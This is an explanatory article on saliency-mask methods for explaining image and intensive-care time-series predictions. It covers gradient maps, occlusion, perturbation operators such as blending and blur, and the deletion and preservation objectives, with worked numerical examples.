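# Saliency masks: explaining a black-box prediction by hiding parts of the input

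## What is a saliency mask, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A saliency mask is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, with the same shape as the input to a trained model. Each number corresponds to one feature of the input, such as a pixel or a patient's heart rate at a given hour. A value of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it completely. A search procedure sets the values so that the model's response to the altered input shows which features the original prediction depended on. Fong and Vedaldi developed the technique for image classifiers in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted it to multivariate time series, which track several quantities over time, in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021).

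### A fixed model and one prediction

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer neural network on 1.3 million photographs. It takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category. One of their test pictures shows a dog and a ball, and the network gives "pomeranian" the highest probability. The output doesn't show which of the 50,176 pixels mattered. The network may have relied on the dog itself or on the surroundings in which such dogs tend to appear.

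A second case comes from intensive care. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) reports that death rates there are the highest of any hospital unit, from 10% to 29% depending on age and illness. Hospitals want to spot the patients at risk early. Doctors have long had risk scores for this, such as the Simplified Acute Physiology Score of 1984, which they can add up by hand from a few abnormal readings, so they can see which readings raised the score.

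In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) instead used a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step. They built it from the records of 22,988 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. The input consists of 48 hourly values for each of a few dozen variables, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, and the output is the probability that the patient will die within the next 48 hours. On patients outside the training set, the model reaches an AUC of about 0.79, which means that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived about 79% of the time. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained their own version on 31 variables, so its input is 1,488 numbers.

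For both networks, we want to know which parts of a particular input the prediction depends on. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, use the term feature attribution for methods that score each feature by its influence on the model. They call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Saliency masks are local, so each picture or patient gets a new one. A mask explains the model's prediction, not the patient's illness, so if the mortality model gives a healthy patient a high risk, a good mask will show which parts of the input led to the mistake.

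### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked at what tiny changes to the input do to the output. Let S(x) be the network's score for one class, say "pomeranian", and let x₀ be the picture in question. Close to x₀ a straight-line approximation holds:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀)

Here w is the gradient, the list of derivatives of S with respect to each pixel at x₀. A large entry in w means a slight change to that pixel moves the score a lot. Back-propagation, which also computes the gradients used to train a network, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the layers. The gradient map shows the absolute value of each entry. For a colour picture, it shows the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels.

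These maps carry information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and got 46.4% of the test images wrong, using a network trained without object locations. The winning entry, whose training included them, got 29.9% wrong. But the maps are blotchy, and Fong and Vedaldi show several with strong responses in parts of the picture that have no obvious connection with the object.

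Back-propagation needs the network's internal weights, yet these networks are often called black boxes. The term has two uses. In the first, a researcher chooses to ignore the internals. Fong and Vedaldi define a black box as a map from inputs to outputs, typically the product of an opaque learning process, and they study how the output responds when the input changes. In the second, the researcher has no access to the internals, as with a commercial service that returns only a label. The masks of 2017 and 2021 suit black boxes only in the first sense, because both procedures send an error signal back through the network to adjust the mask. The method of Tonekaboni and colleagues needs only the model's outputs, plus data for training a second network, so it would work in either case. For masks, then, a black box is a trained model that stays fixed and is studied only through how its output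 responds to its input, whether or not its internals are accessible.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus tried a blunter method, sliding a grey square over the picture and recording, at each position, the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. In a picture of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowers the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball is still in view the top label becomes "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer is the lettering on the car, but the output depends most on the wheel. Here, strong activity inside the network was a poor guide to what the classification depended on, which is a good argument for testing the output directly.

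Occlusion is still in use. *Applicability Evaluation of Selected xAI Methods for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) applies it to networks that process signal pulses, hiding a stretch of the input by replacing it with zeros. The error rises steeply when the hidden stretch reaches the signal's arrival, but the signal's later decay has little influence.

The drawback of hiding a patch is that someone has to choose its size and shape before seeing any result. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) explains that hiding one pixel at a time doesn't solve this, because a single pixel has a negligible effect on the score. The paper studies networks that search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The astronomers hid rings 5 pixels wide and disks of growing radius instead. They could justify those shapes because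 lensed images lie at a characteristic distance from the centre of the lens, but few problems have a known geometry to guide the choice.

The size of the patch also matters. In an appendix, *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on another way of making saliency maps, shows occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" with six patch sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels. It settles on 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, a choice based on how the map looks. In some regions of these maps, covering the picture raises the score, perhaps because another class is present there.

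### The argument from a linear model

Fong and Vedaldi objected to the plain gradient on more basic grounds than blotchiness. Suppose that the model is linear:

f(x) = w · x + b

The gradient of f is w for every x, so a gradient map of this model is the same for every input and cannot show what was special about any one of them.

Now suppose we multiply each feature by its own mask value mᵢ before it enters the model. The output becomes the sum of wᵢmᵢxᵢ over all features, plus b, and its derivative with respect to mᵢ is wᵢxᵢ. This derivative is large only where the weight and the feature value are both large, so it does depend on the input.

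An invented risk score with three variables shows the difference. Each variable is scaled so that 0 is the average patient and 1 is one standard deviation above average, and b is 0.5.

| Variable | Weight w (the gradient) | Patient A: x | Patient A: w × x | Patient B: x | Patient B: w × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Heart rate | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Oxygen saturation | −1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

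Both patients score 5 and have the same gradient map, which ranks lactate highest even though patient A's lactate is exactly average. The derivative with respect to the mask attributes A's score to a fast heart rate and low oxygen, and B's almost entirely to lactate. Because the model is linear, each derivative also gives the exact effect of hiding that variable completely. Hiding lactate lowers B's score from 5 to 1 and leaves A's unchanged.

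Simonyan and colleagues had started from the same linear model and drawn the opposite conclusion. They thought it easy to see that the size of w gives the importance of each pixel. Both sides have the mathematics right but disagree about what "important" should mean. A nurse who wants to know which reading would shift patient A's risk most if it changed should look at w and watch the lactate, while a relative who asks why patient A has a score of 5 needs w × x.

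The objection is weaker for a neural network, because its gradient does change from one input to the next. Fong and Vedaldi say the problem is "reduced but not eliminated" there, and suggest it as a reason why gradient maps look so diffuse. The effect of masking also depends on how the feature is scaled, because multiplying by a mask value of 0 replaces the feature with zero. On the scale above, zero stands for an average patient. If lactate were in its raw units, zero would stand for a patient with no lactate at all, and w × x would be different.

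### An explanation as a rule that can fail

The argument rests on Fong and Vedaldi's general view that an explanation is a rule that predicts how the black box will respond to certain inputs. Examples are "the output is +1 exactly when the picture shows a robin" and "the output stays the same when the picture is rotated". One can measure how faithful a rule is by how often its predictions are wrong, which for the robin rule is the classifier's own error rate.

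A rule can also be true but uninformative. "The output stays the same under rotations of up to θ degrees" always holds for θ = 0, so the goal is to find the largest angle for which the rule still holds. A local explanation is the same kind of rule, but it covers only inputs near x₀.

The straight-line approximation behind the gradient map is also a local rule, and for a linear model its predictions are perfect. Yet Fong and Vedaldi reject it in this very case, so accuracy is evidently not enough for them. They argue that the meaning of an explanation depends in large part on the meaning of the changes made to the input. The gradient covers arbitrary small shifts in pixel values, which don't correspond to anything a person would do to a photograph. Someone who wants to know which regions the output depends on should delete regions. Covert and colleagues later applied this idea across the field.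 They describe gradients as infinitesimal perturbations and count 26 methods that simulate removing features. These methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise each feature's influence.

A mask yields a testable prediction that blurring the region it marks will lower the model's score. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on a picture of a truck. Another saliency method had highlighted the back bumper, but when they blurred a box around it, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered the score sharply. The comparison is biased towards the mask, which was found by searching for such a drop, but it still counts against reading the bumper as evidence for "truck", at least when the change is blurring.

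In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask picked out a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. The likely cause is that the training pictures for that class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of those Fong and Vedaldi looked through.

### One number per feature, found together

Occlusion already permits this kind of check by deleting regions, but it has no way to judge regions in combination. In a picture of two pomeranians, covering either one barely changes the score, because the other is enough for the network to make the same prediction. The occlusion map is therefore almost blank over both dogs. Only hiding both at once reveals that the prediction depends on them.

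Hospital data contain many such duplicates. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that removing a single measurement does not eliminate its effect, since neighbouring hours are correlated. Some neighbouring values in their data are exact copies, because they filled each hour that had no new laboratory result with the previous one. Combinations also matter because a change in heart rate without a matching change in blood pressure can be a sign that a patient is becoming unstable, which neither reading shows by itself.

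With 1,488 features, there are 2 to the power of 1,488 ways to choose which ones to hide. That number has 448 digits, so trying every combination is impossible. A mask avoids this by giving each feature a number between 0 and 1, where a feature at 0.7 is mostly itself and partly its replacement. A computer can then calculate the effect of nudging any of the numbers up or down, and improve all of them together in small steps. Crabbé and van der Schaar start with 0.5 everywhere, so that no feature has an advantage. They run the altered record through the mortality model, compare the new probability with the old one, adjust all 1,488 numbers and repeat, typically about a thousand times. By the end, most of the numbers are close to 0 or 1. They form a grid with a row for each hour and a column for each variable.

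## How does a mask turn an input into a perturbed input?

Crabbé and van der Schaar treat this grid as a matrix. They write a patient's record as X, with T rows for the time steps and d columns for the variables, so x(t, i) is the value of variable i at time t. A mask for the record is a matrix M of the same size, whose entries m(t, i) all lie between 0 and 1:

M ∈ [0, 1]^(T × d)

For the mortality model, T is 48 and d is 31.

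For a picture, Fong and Vedaldi define the mask as a function that gives each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 and 1, which applies to the pixel's red, green and blue channels alike. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give each colour its own mask value, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values instead of 50,176. They wanted masks that could reveal a colour bias in the training data, which one value per pixel can't do because it hides all three colours together.

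*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) starts with a mask whose values are all 0 or 1, then allows any value in between because it searches for the mask using gradients.

The perturbation operator is the rule that applies a mask to an input. It produces the perturbed input, an array of the same shape as the original, which then goes into the unchanged model.

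### Blending with a replacement value

The mortality model takes 1,488 numbers and cannot run on 1,487, so hiding a heart rate means putting another number in its place. Wagner and colleagues make the same point about pictures: it isn't possible to remove information from one without replacing it. Most perturbation operators therefore compute a weighted average of the original value x and a replacement value r:

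perturbed value = m · x + (1 − m) · r

At m = 1 the result is x, and at m = 0 it is r. The operators differ in where r comes from.

The simplest replacement value is a constant. Fong and Vedaldi use the same average colour for every pixel. Wagner and colleagues use zero, which reduces the formula to m · x. Their pictures have already been normalised as in the network's training, so zero stands for the mean colour of the data, a grey. Fong and colleagues call the same multiplication fade-to-black, but on pictures normalised this way it would fade to grey. For medical records, Crabbé and van der Schaar first standardise every variable so that zero is its average.

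Fong and Vedaldi also try noise, drawing r for each pixel independently from a Gaussian distribution. The same mask can then produce different perturbed pictures on two runs.

For time series, Crabbé and van der Schaar take r from the variable's own recent history. Their moving average covers the W time steps on either side of t, and t itself:

r(t, i) = [x(t − W, i) + … + x(t, i) + … + x(t + W, i)] / (2W + 1)

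A second version uses only past and present values, which suits forecasting, where nobody knows the later ones yet:

r(t, i) = [x(t − W, i) + … + x(t, i)] / (W + 1)

The experiment on hospital data uses the centred version with W = 48. Each record is only 48 hours long, so the window covers the whole record wherever it is centred, and the replacement is in effect the patient's own mean for that variable.

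### Blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it, with weights that fall off with distance. Fong and colleagues define it as follows, where both sums run over all pixels v of the picture:

perturbed value at u = Σ g(u − v) · x(v) / Σ g(u − v)

g(z) = exp(−‖z‖² / 2σ²), with σ = σmax · (1 − m(u))

With blur, the mask value m affects the result only by setting σ, the width of the blur, which determines how far the average reaches. A blend fixes r in advance and uses m to set the proportions of x and r, so the pixel moves in a straight line towards r as m changes. Blur has no such single replacement value.

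As m approaches 1, the width shrinks to zero and all the weight ends up on the pixel itself, so the end condition is still the same. At exactly m = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so Fong and colleagues assume that a width of zero leaves the pixel unchanged. At m = 0 the pixel gets the full width σmax. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the same formula along the time axis, with time steps in place of pixels, and make the same assumption for m = 1.

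Computing this exactly for a picture would be slow, since every pixel can have its own width. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the published implementation of the 2019 method, avoids this by blurring the whole picture in advance at eight evenly spaced widths, from 20 pixels down to none. For each pixel, it then blends the two nearest copies by linear interpolation, so the pair it blends depends on m. A pixel with m = 0.5 is an equal mix of the copies with widths of about 11.4 and 8.6 pixels.

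Euranova's *pertubators*, the documentation for part of a software library called MUPPET, describes a simpler kind of blur, which blends the original picture with one blurred copy. This is an ordinary blend where r is the blurred pixel. With the same maximum width, this blend and the variable-width blur give the same result when a pixel is fully kept or fully hidden, but they look different in between. Halfway, the blend still contains the original's fine detail at half strength or more, while a variable-width blur with a large maximum has removed it.

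### Five heart rates

Suppose that a patient's heart rate over five hours is 80, 82, 120, 84 and 84 beats per minute, and that the mask is 0.25 at the third hour and 1 everywhere else. Only the third value changes. It keeps a quarter of the original, which contributes 0.25 × 120 = 30, and the replacement supplies the rest:

- With zero as the replacement, the perturbed value is 30.
- The mean of the whole series is 90, which gives 30 + 0.75 × 90 = 97.5.
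- The centred three-step average is (82 + 120 + 84) / 3, or about 95.3, which gives 101.5.
- The two-step past average is (82 + 120) / 2 = 101, which gives 105.75.

The table adds the temporal blur, with σmax set to one time step, and shows what happens at other mask values.

| Operator | m = 0.75 | m = 0.25 | m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Mean of the series | 112.5 | 97.5 | 90 |
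| Centred average, three steps | 113.8 | 101.5 | 95.3 |
| Past average, two steps | 115.25 | 105.75 | 101 |
| Temporal blur, σmax = 1 | 120.0 | 102.7 | 97.8 |

Estimating the third reading from its neighbours alone would give about 83. None of the averages comes down that far, even at m = 0, because each includes the reading it is supposed to hide. When the average covers n values, the hidden reading's weight in the perturbed value is m + (1 − m)/n. With three values and m = 0, a third of the spike remains. Over a full 48-hour record, the weight at m = 0 is only 1/48, so the patient's overall mean hides a single reading much more thoroughly than a short window does.

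Because its maximum width is small here, the blur has almost no effect when m is close to 1. At m = 0.75, its width is a quarter of a time step, so each neighbouring hour has a weight of about 0.0003 relative to the reading itself, and the heart rate stays at 120. The moving average lowers it to 113.8 at the same mask value. Crabbé and van der Schaar use this small maximum width in their tests on artificial data. With a maximum of 20 pixels, as in Facebook's program, a mask value of 0.75 gives a width of about 5 pixels and a visible blur.

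### What counts as a perturbation operator?

Crabbé and van der Schaar give a general definition that covers their own operators and leaves room for others. It has two numbered conditions.

1. The perturbed value of variable i at time t may depend on the whole record X, but on only one mask value, m(t, i). It must be differentiable in that mask value between 0 and 1, and continuous at both ends.
2. When m(t, i) = 1, the perturbed value is the original x(t, i).

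Under the first condition, no other mask value may enter the calculation, so the averages have to come from the original record, including readings that the mask hides elsewhere. Suppose we hide hours two, three and four of the heart-rate series completely, using the centred three-step average. The result is 80, 94, 95.3, 96, 84. The one-hour spike has become a three-hour plateau, because each of the three replacements includes the 120. Hiding hour two alone gives 80, 94, 120, 84, 84, where the spike in the next hour has raised the hidden reading from 82 to 94. A model that reacts to any raised heart rate could still react to both records.

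The search improves the mask by small nudges, so it needs the derivative of the model's output with respect to each mask value. For a blend, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂m = ∂f/∂(perturbed value) · (x − r)

The first factor is the model's ordinary gradient at the perturbed input, and the second is the difference between the original value and its replacement. For a linear model with r = 0, the product is w · x, which Fong and Vedaldi preferred to the plain gradient. An operator that rounded every mask value to 0 or 1 would give no useful gradient, because a small change, such as from 0.30 to 0.31, would have no effect and the derivative would be zero almost everywhere. Continuity at m = 1, together with the second condition, ensures that a feature with a mask value just below 1 stays close to its original value.

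A mask value has no effect when the factor x − r is zero. The 31 variables in the hospital data include age, gender and ethnicity, which don't change during a 48-hour record. Averaging or blurring them over time leaves them unchanged, so x − r is zero for all three. The mortality model may depend heavily on age, but its output will be the same whether the mask value for age is 0 or 1. Similarly, blurring a uniformly blue patch of sky changes it only near its edges.

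### Static and dynamic operators

Crabbé and van der Schaar call an operator dynamic if it builds the perturbed value from the same variable's values at neighbouring times. Formally, there must be two whole numbers W₁ and W₂, not both zero, such that the perturbed value at time t has a non-zero derivative with respect to x(t′, i) for every t′ from t − W₁ to t + W₂ within the record. This can only hold for m below 1, since at m = 1 the neighbours drop out. W₁ is the number of earlier time steps the operator uses, and W₂ is the number of later ones. The centred moving average has W₁ = W₂ = W, and the past-only average has W₁ = W and W₂ = 0.

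Replacing a value with zero, another constant or noise is static, because the neighbouring values play no part. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that multiplying the record by the mask is also static, because it is the moving-average formula with the average set to zero. They want dynamic operators to capture local changes, such as a sudden rise in blood pressure. A moving average pulls such a rise towards the level around it, so the change in the model's output depends on how the reading differed from nearby readings. However, all three of their operators use only values of the same variable over time, so the replacement for a heart rate depends on other heart rates but not on the blood pressure in the same hour.

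The choice among the three perturbations somewhat affects the finished mask. In a test on artificial series with three variables, masks based on the temporal blur and on the moving average agreed on 85% of the entries, and each agreed with masks based on the past-only average on 80%. Exactly a third of the entries in those series determine the label. Two masks that each marked a third of the entries at random would agree on about 56%, so the agreement is well above chance but not complete.

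### The linearity requirement

The definition also requires the operator to be linear in the record. For a fixed mask, perturbing the sum of two records must give the sum of the two perturbed records, and doubling a record must double the result. The averages, the blurs and replacement by zero all satisfy this.

A linear operator turns a record of zeros into another record of zeros. Blending with a non-zero constant r turns it into (1 − m) · r, so that operator is not linear, and neither is one that uses noise, for the same reason. Operators that take replacement values from a trained network are generally not linear either, since such networks seldom are. The software library tint, which includes methods for explaining time-series models, offers a version of the mask with network-generated replacements.

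Whether replacing values with a constant satisfies linearity depends on the units. Replacing raw heart rates with a population average of 85 violates it, but if we standardise the data first, the same replacement becomes zero and satisfies it. This dependence makes linearity hard to defend as a requirement, and the search doesn't appear to need it. The search differentiates with respect to the mask values, and the two numbered conditions are enough for that. Linearity is better treated as a description of the operators that Crabbé and van der Schaar use than as a reason to exclude others.

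### Does 1 mean keep or hide?

Fong and Vedaldi give their constant, noise and blur operators in one three-line formula. In the constant and noise lines, the mask value m(u) multiplies the original pixel, so a value of 1 keeps it. In the blur line, however, the blur width is σ₀ · m(u), where σ₀ is 10, so a value of 1 blurs the pixel most and a value of 0 leaves it sharp.

The blur line is almost certainly a slip. Fong and Vedaldi mostly look for a small region whose removal destroys the prediction, which they call the deletion game. To keep the region small, they penalise each mask value for its distance from 1, which works if 1 means untouched. With the blur line as printed, the penalty would favour blurring the entire picture. They also found lower mask values at the eyes than at the feet in pictures of animals and concluded that the eyes mattered more to the classifier, which follows if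 low values mark what the mask deletes. The 2019 and 2021 papers both set the blur width to σmax · (1 − m), which makes the blur strongest at m = 0.

A finished mask from the deletion game can be confusing to look at because the important features have values near 0. Fong and Vedaldi subtract the mask from 1 before displaying it beside other saliency maps. Wagner and colleagues do the same, partly because a deletion mask with separate values for red, green and blue shows the picture in complementary colours. For deletion, Crabbé and van der Schaar instead feed 1 − M into the operator, so that a high value in M marks an important feature in both games, even though the operator hides that feature in deletion. Facebook's program also does this, and tint returns 1 minus its internal mask in deletion mode.

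Euranova's library uses the opposite convention throughout its documentation, in which 0 preserves the original value and 1 perturbs it. One operator, which replaces table entries with random samples, is documented this way, but its code computes m · x + (1 − m) · r, which keeps the original at m = 1. Anyone moving a mask between programs can catch such a reversal by running the operator on a mask of all ones and comparing the result with the original input.

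## How is the right mask found?

A perturbation operator turns any mask into an input for the model, but most masks are useless as explanations. Finding a useful one requires an objective, which is a formula that scores every mask, and a search for a mask with a low score. The objective defines what the mask is supposed to show, so two people studying the same prediction with different objectives can get different masks without either making a mistake.

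### Deletion, preservation and both at once

In the deletion game, the search for a small region whose removal destroys the prediction, Fong and Vedaldi minimise

λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Here Φ(x₀; m) is the perturbed input and f_c is the model's score for class c, usually a probability. The sum measures how much the mask hides, and λ is the penalty for hiding one pixel completely. Hiding a pixel completely improves the objective only if it lowers the score by more than λ. Without the first term, the search could hide the whole picture.

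The preservation game looks for the smallest part that, kept alone, preserves the prediction:

λ · Σ m(u) − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The sum now measures how much the mask keeps, and the minus sign rewards a high score.

The two games can mark very different regions. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, played both on a picture of seals. The preserved region is tiny and shows parts of one seal's face and whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier labels it a seal with over 90% confidence. The deleted region is much larger, because deletion has to remove the evidence of every seal. Likewise, in the earlier picture of two pomeranians, preservation could keep one dog, while deletion would have to hide both.

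Dabkowski and Gal wanted one mask that does well at both games, so they minimise

λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ · f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

TV(M) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth masks. AV(M) is the average mask value and favours small ones. The third term, for the preservation game, is 0.69 if the kept region alone has a class probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The fourth, for the deletion game, inverts the mask and penalises whatever class probability remains. They raise that probability to the power λ₄ = 0.3, so a remaining probability of 0.01 still counts as 0.25 before weighting, and lowering it further still reduces the total noticeably.

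Fong and colleagues use a simpler hybrid, which maximises the score inside the mask minus the score outside it. With two pomeranians, both hybrids favour marking both dogs, since a dog left outside keeps the outside score high. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) writes all these objectives as a weighted sum of a loss on the kept part and a loss on the rest, so setting either weight to zero gives back a single game.

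### Raising a score or reproducing an output

Fong and Vedaldi's formulation of preservation rewards any increase in the score, even above its original value. Fong and colleagues show a picture where keeping about 15% of the image gives a higher score than keeping all of it. Suppose the mortality model gives a patient a 30% risk of death. A mask that keeps only the alarming readings could raise the score to 90%. It would show which readings point to a high risk, but it wouldn't explain why the model predicted 30%.

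The alternative is to reproduce the original output. For a single number, the squared error does this:

(f(perturbed input) − f(original input))²

An output that is too high now increases the loss as much as one that is too low. For a list of class probabilities y, the usual choice is the cross-entropy −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ, where ŷ is the list for the perturbed input. It is smallest when the two lists are equal.

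However, some cross-entropy costs raise the class score instead of reproducing the original output. *NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) describes its cost as a distance between the two predictions, but its formula replaces the highest original probability with 1 and the others with 0. This leaves only −log ŷ_c, where c is the most probable class. If the original output was 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", the full cross-entropy is lowest at exactly those values, but the NeuroMask cost is lowest when "dog" reaches 1.

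### One round of the search

NeuroMask's procedure is typical of how the search itself works. It uses two identical copies of the trained model, with all their weights frozen. One receives the original input and the other the perturbed one. Each round has four steps:

1. Blend the input with its replacement as the current mask says.
2. Run the fixed model on the result.
3. Compare the output with the original output, or read off the class score, and add the penalties on the mask.
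4. Send the gradient of this cost back through the model to the mask, and change only the mask.

Alzantot and colleagues compute each mask value as 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w can be any real number, so the value stays between 0 and 1. Other methods clip the values to this range after every step.

A model with three features is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that its output is 0 when all three have their replacement values, and that restoring them adds 3, 1 and 0.2, which gives an original output of 4.2. We want to reproduce that output with a small mask, so we minimise

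(4.2 − 3m₁ − m₂ − 0.2m₃)² + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + m₃)

With λ = 1 and every mask value starting at 0.5, the output is 2.1, which is 2.1 too low. The derivative of the cost is −2 · 2.1 · 3 + 1 = −11.6 for the first mask value, −3.2 for the second and +0.16 for the third. Moving each value against its derivative, with a step size of 0.01, gives a mask of about (0.616, 0.532, 0.498) and an output of 2.48. The first two values rise because restoring those features reduces the error by more than it increases the mask penalty, while the third falls slightly.

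### A weight with no natural value

If we repeat these steps until nothing changes, the mask that results depends on λ:

| λ | Best mask | Output (original: 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 1, 0) | 4.0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.7, 0) | 3.7 |
| 10 | (0.84, 0, 0) | 2.53 |

A feature is partly hidden when showing slightly more of it would reduce the error by as much as it would increase the penalty. This happens when twice the shortfall times the feature's contribution equals λ. At λ = 1, the second feature meets this condition when the shortfall is 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from hiding the third feature and 0.3 from hiding 30% of the second.

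The second feature therefore gets 1, 0.7 or 0, and we can't determine from the model which is right. The right λ also depends on the scale of the output. If we multiply every output by 10, the squared error grows a hundredfold, and λ = 10 now gives the mask that λ = 0.1 gave before. A weight that works well for one model can therefore be badly wrong for another. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of related methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions mean something only relative to such choices and that researchers should report these choices.

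The score-raising objective also depends on λ, but more crudely. In this linear case, it keeps every feature whose contribution exceeds λ and hides those that contribute less, so it keeps all three at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 10.

### Spurious masks

Neural networks cause a further problem that doesn't arise with a linear model. Fong and Vedaldi found that using their deletion objective alone often produces masks that disrupt the network's prediction with a fine pattern instead of removing the object. In a picture of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. In another picture, it put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky when it could have deleted a pole. In both cases, the network no longer recognised the picture correctly.

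Dabkowski and Gal show a more extreme case, in which a mask changes a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference, yet the classifier no longer detects the cat at all. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, point out that searching for a deletion mask is much like searching for an adversarial example, apart from the smoothness penalty.

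A spurious mask reflects something true about the network, since the score does fall. But Fong and Vedaldi want to explain how the network behaves in normal use, where such a pattern would almost never appear. Replacing the hidden parts with constant colours or noise makes sharp contrasts possible, so it produces spurious masks more easily than blurring does.

### Low resolution, smoothness and jitter

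Fong and Vedaldi use three remedies together. The first is to search over a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold in each direction to match the picture. This leaves 784 values to choose instead of 50,176. They also blur the enlarged mask with a Gaussian 5 pixels wide, so it cannot change sharply from one pixel to the next.

The second is a total-variation penalty, which sums the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power β = 3. A jump from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 to the penalty, but four steps of 0.25 add only 4 × 0.25³ = 0.06, so the penalty is much smaller for gradual edges than for sharp ones. It also favours compact shapes. On a grid of 28 by 28 cells, a checkerboard of zeros and ones has 1,512 neighbouring pairs that differ by 1, while a 10 by 10 square has 40. With the 2017 weight of 0.01, the penalty is 15.1 for the checkerboard and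 0.4 for the square. A class probability can fall by at most 1, which is too little to offset the checkerboard's penalty.

The third remedy is jitter. In each round, they shift the picture and the mask relative to each other by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3, and they minimise the average score over these shifts. A mask that hides a dog's face still works when it is two pixels off, but a fine pattern that has to line up with particular pixels does not. The full objective is

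λ₁ · Σ (1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m|^β + average over shifts of f_c(Φ(shifted x₀; m))

with λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01. They run 300 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1, using the Adam optimiser, a common variant of gradient descent. The starting mask hides a disk in the centre of the picture. They pick the smallest disk that achieves 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole picture would cause.

Qi and colleagues measured how much the smoothness penalty matters. They used the 2017 objective with a different search and tested each mask by removing the marked pixels from the picture and, separately, by adding them to a blurred copy. Without the penalty, removing the pixels marked by full-resolution masks lowered the average class probability slightly further, to 0.031 instead of 0.034. But those pixels supported the prediction less well when added to the blurred copy, where the average probability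 fell from 0.525 to 0.371. With masks of 28 by 28 values, it fell only from 0.570 to 0.518, which suggests that low resolution already prevents many spurious masks.

As a further remedy, Dabkowski and Gal vary what replaces the hidden parts of the picture. For each perturbed picture, they choose with equal probability between a strongly blurred copy and a random colour with noise. A pattern that depends on one particular replacement then fails at least half the time.

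Smoothing has drawbacks. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks did poorly on very small objects, and they blame the area and smoothness penalties. Dabkowski and Gal call the 2017 masks blurry and imprecise for the same reason. A coarse mask also can't follow thin shapes. Qi and colleagues needed the full resolution for the legs of a daddy longlegs. The smoothness penalty adds another weight with no natural value.

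### Fixing the area

The 2017 objective adds up the model's score, the amount of the picture that is hidden and a measure of the mask's roughness. Fong and colleagues object that these quantities have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area, the fraction of the picture that the mask keeps, and look for the mask of that area with the highest score. This leaves only the trade-off between area and score, which they show by repeating the search for several areas.

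Forcing a mask to have a given area is harder than it sounds. A penalty on the average value would accept a mask with 0.3 everywhere as a mask of area 30%, although it singles out nothing. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare the sorted list with a target list of zeros followed by ones:

R_a(m) = ‖sorted(m) − r_a‖²

For ten pixels and an area of 30%, the target r_a has seven zeros and then three ones. A mask whose sorted values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 has a penalty of 0.10. A mask with 0.3 everywhere has the same average but a penalty of 2.1. Sorting discards the pixels' positions, so the penalty influences how many pixels the mask keeps but not which ones.

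This penalty also needs a weight, which Fong and colleagues start at 300 and double after one third and again after two thirds of the 1,600 rounds. They argue that the exact number matters little because they want the constraint to hold almost exactly, so they make the weight as large as the computation allows. In the 2017 objective, by contrast, the weight determines how much score the search trades for a smaller mask.

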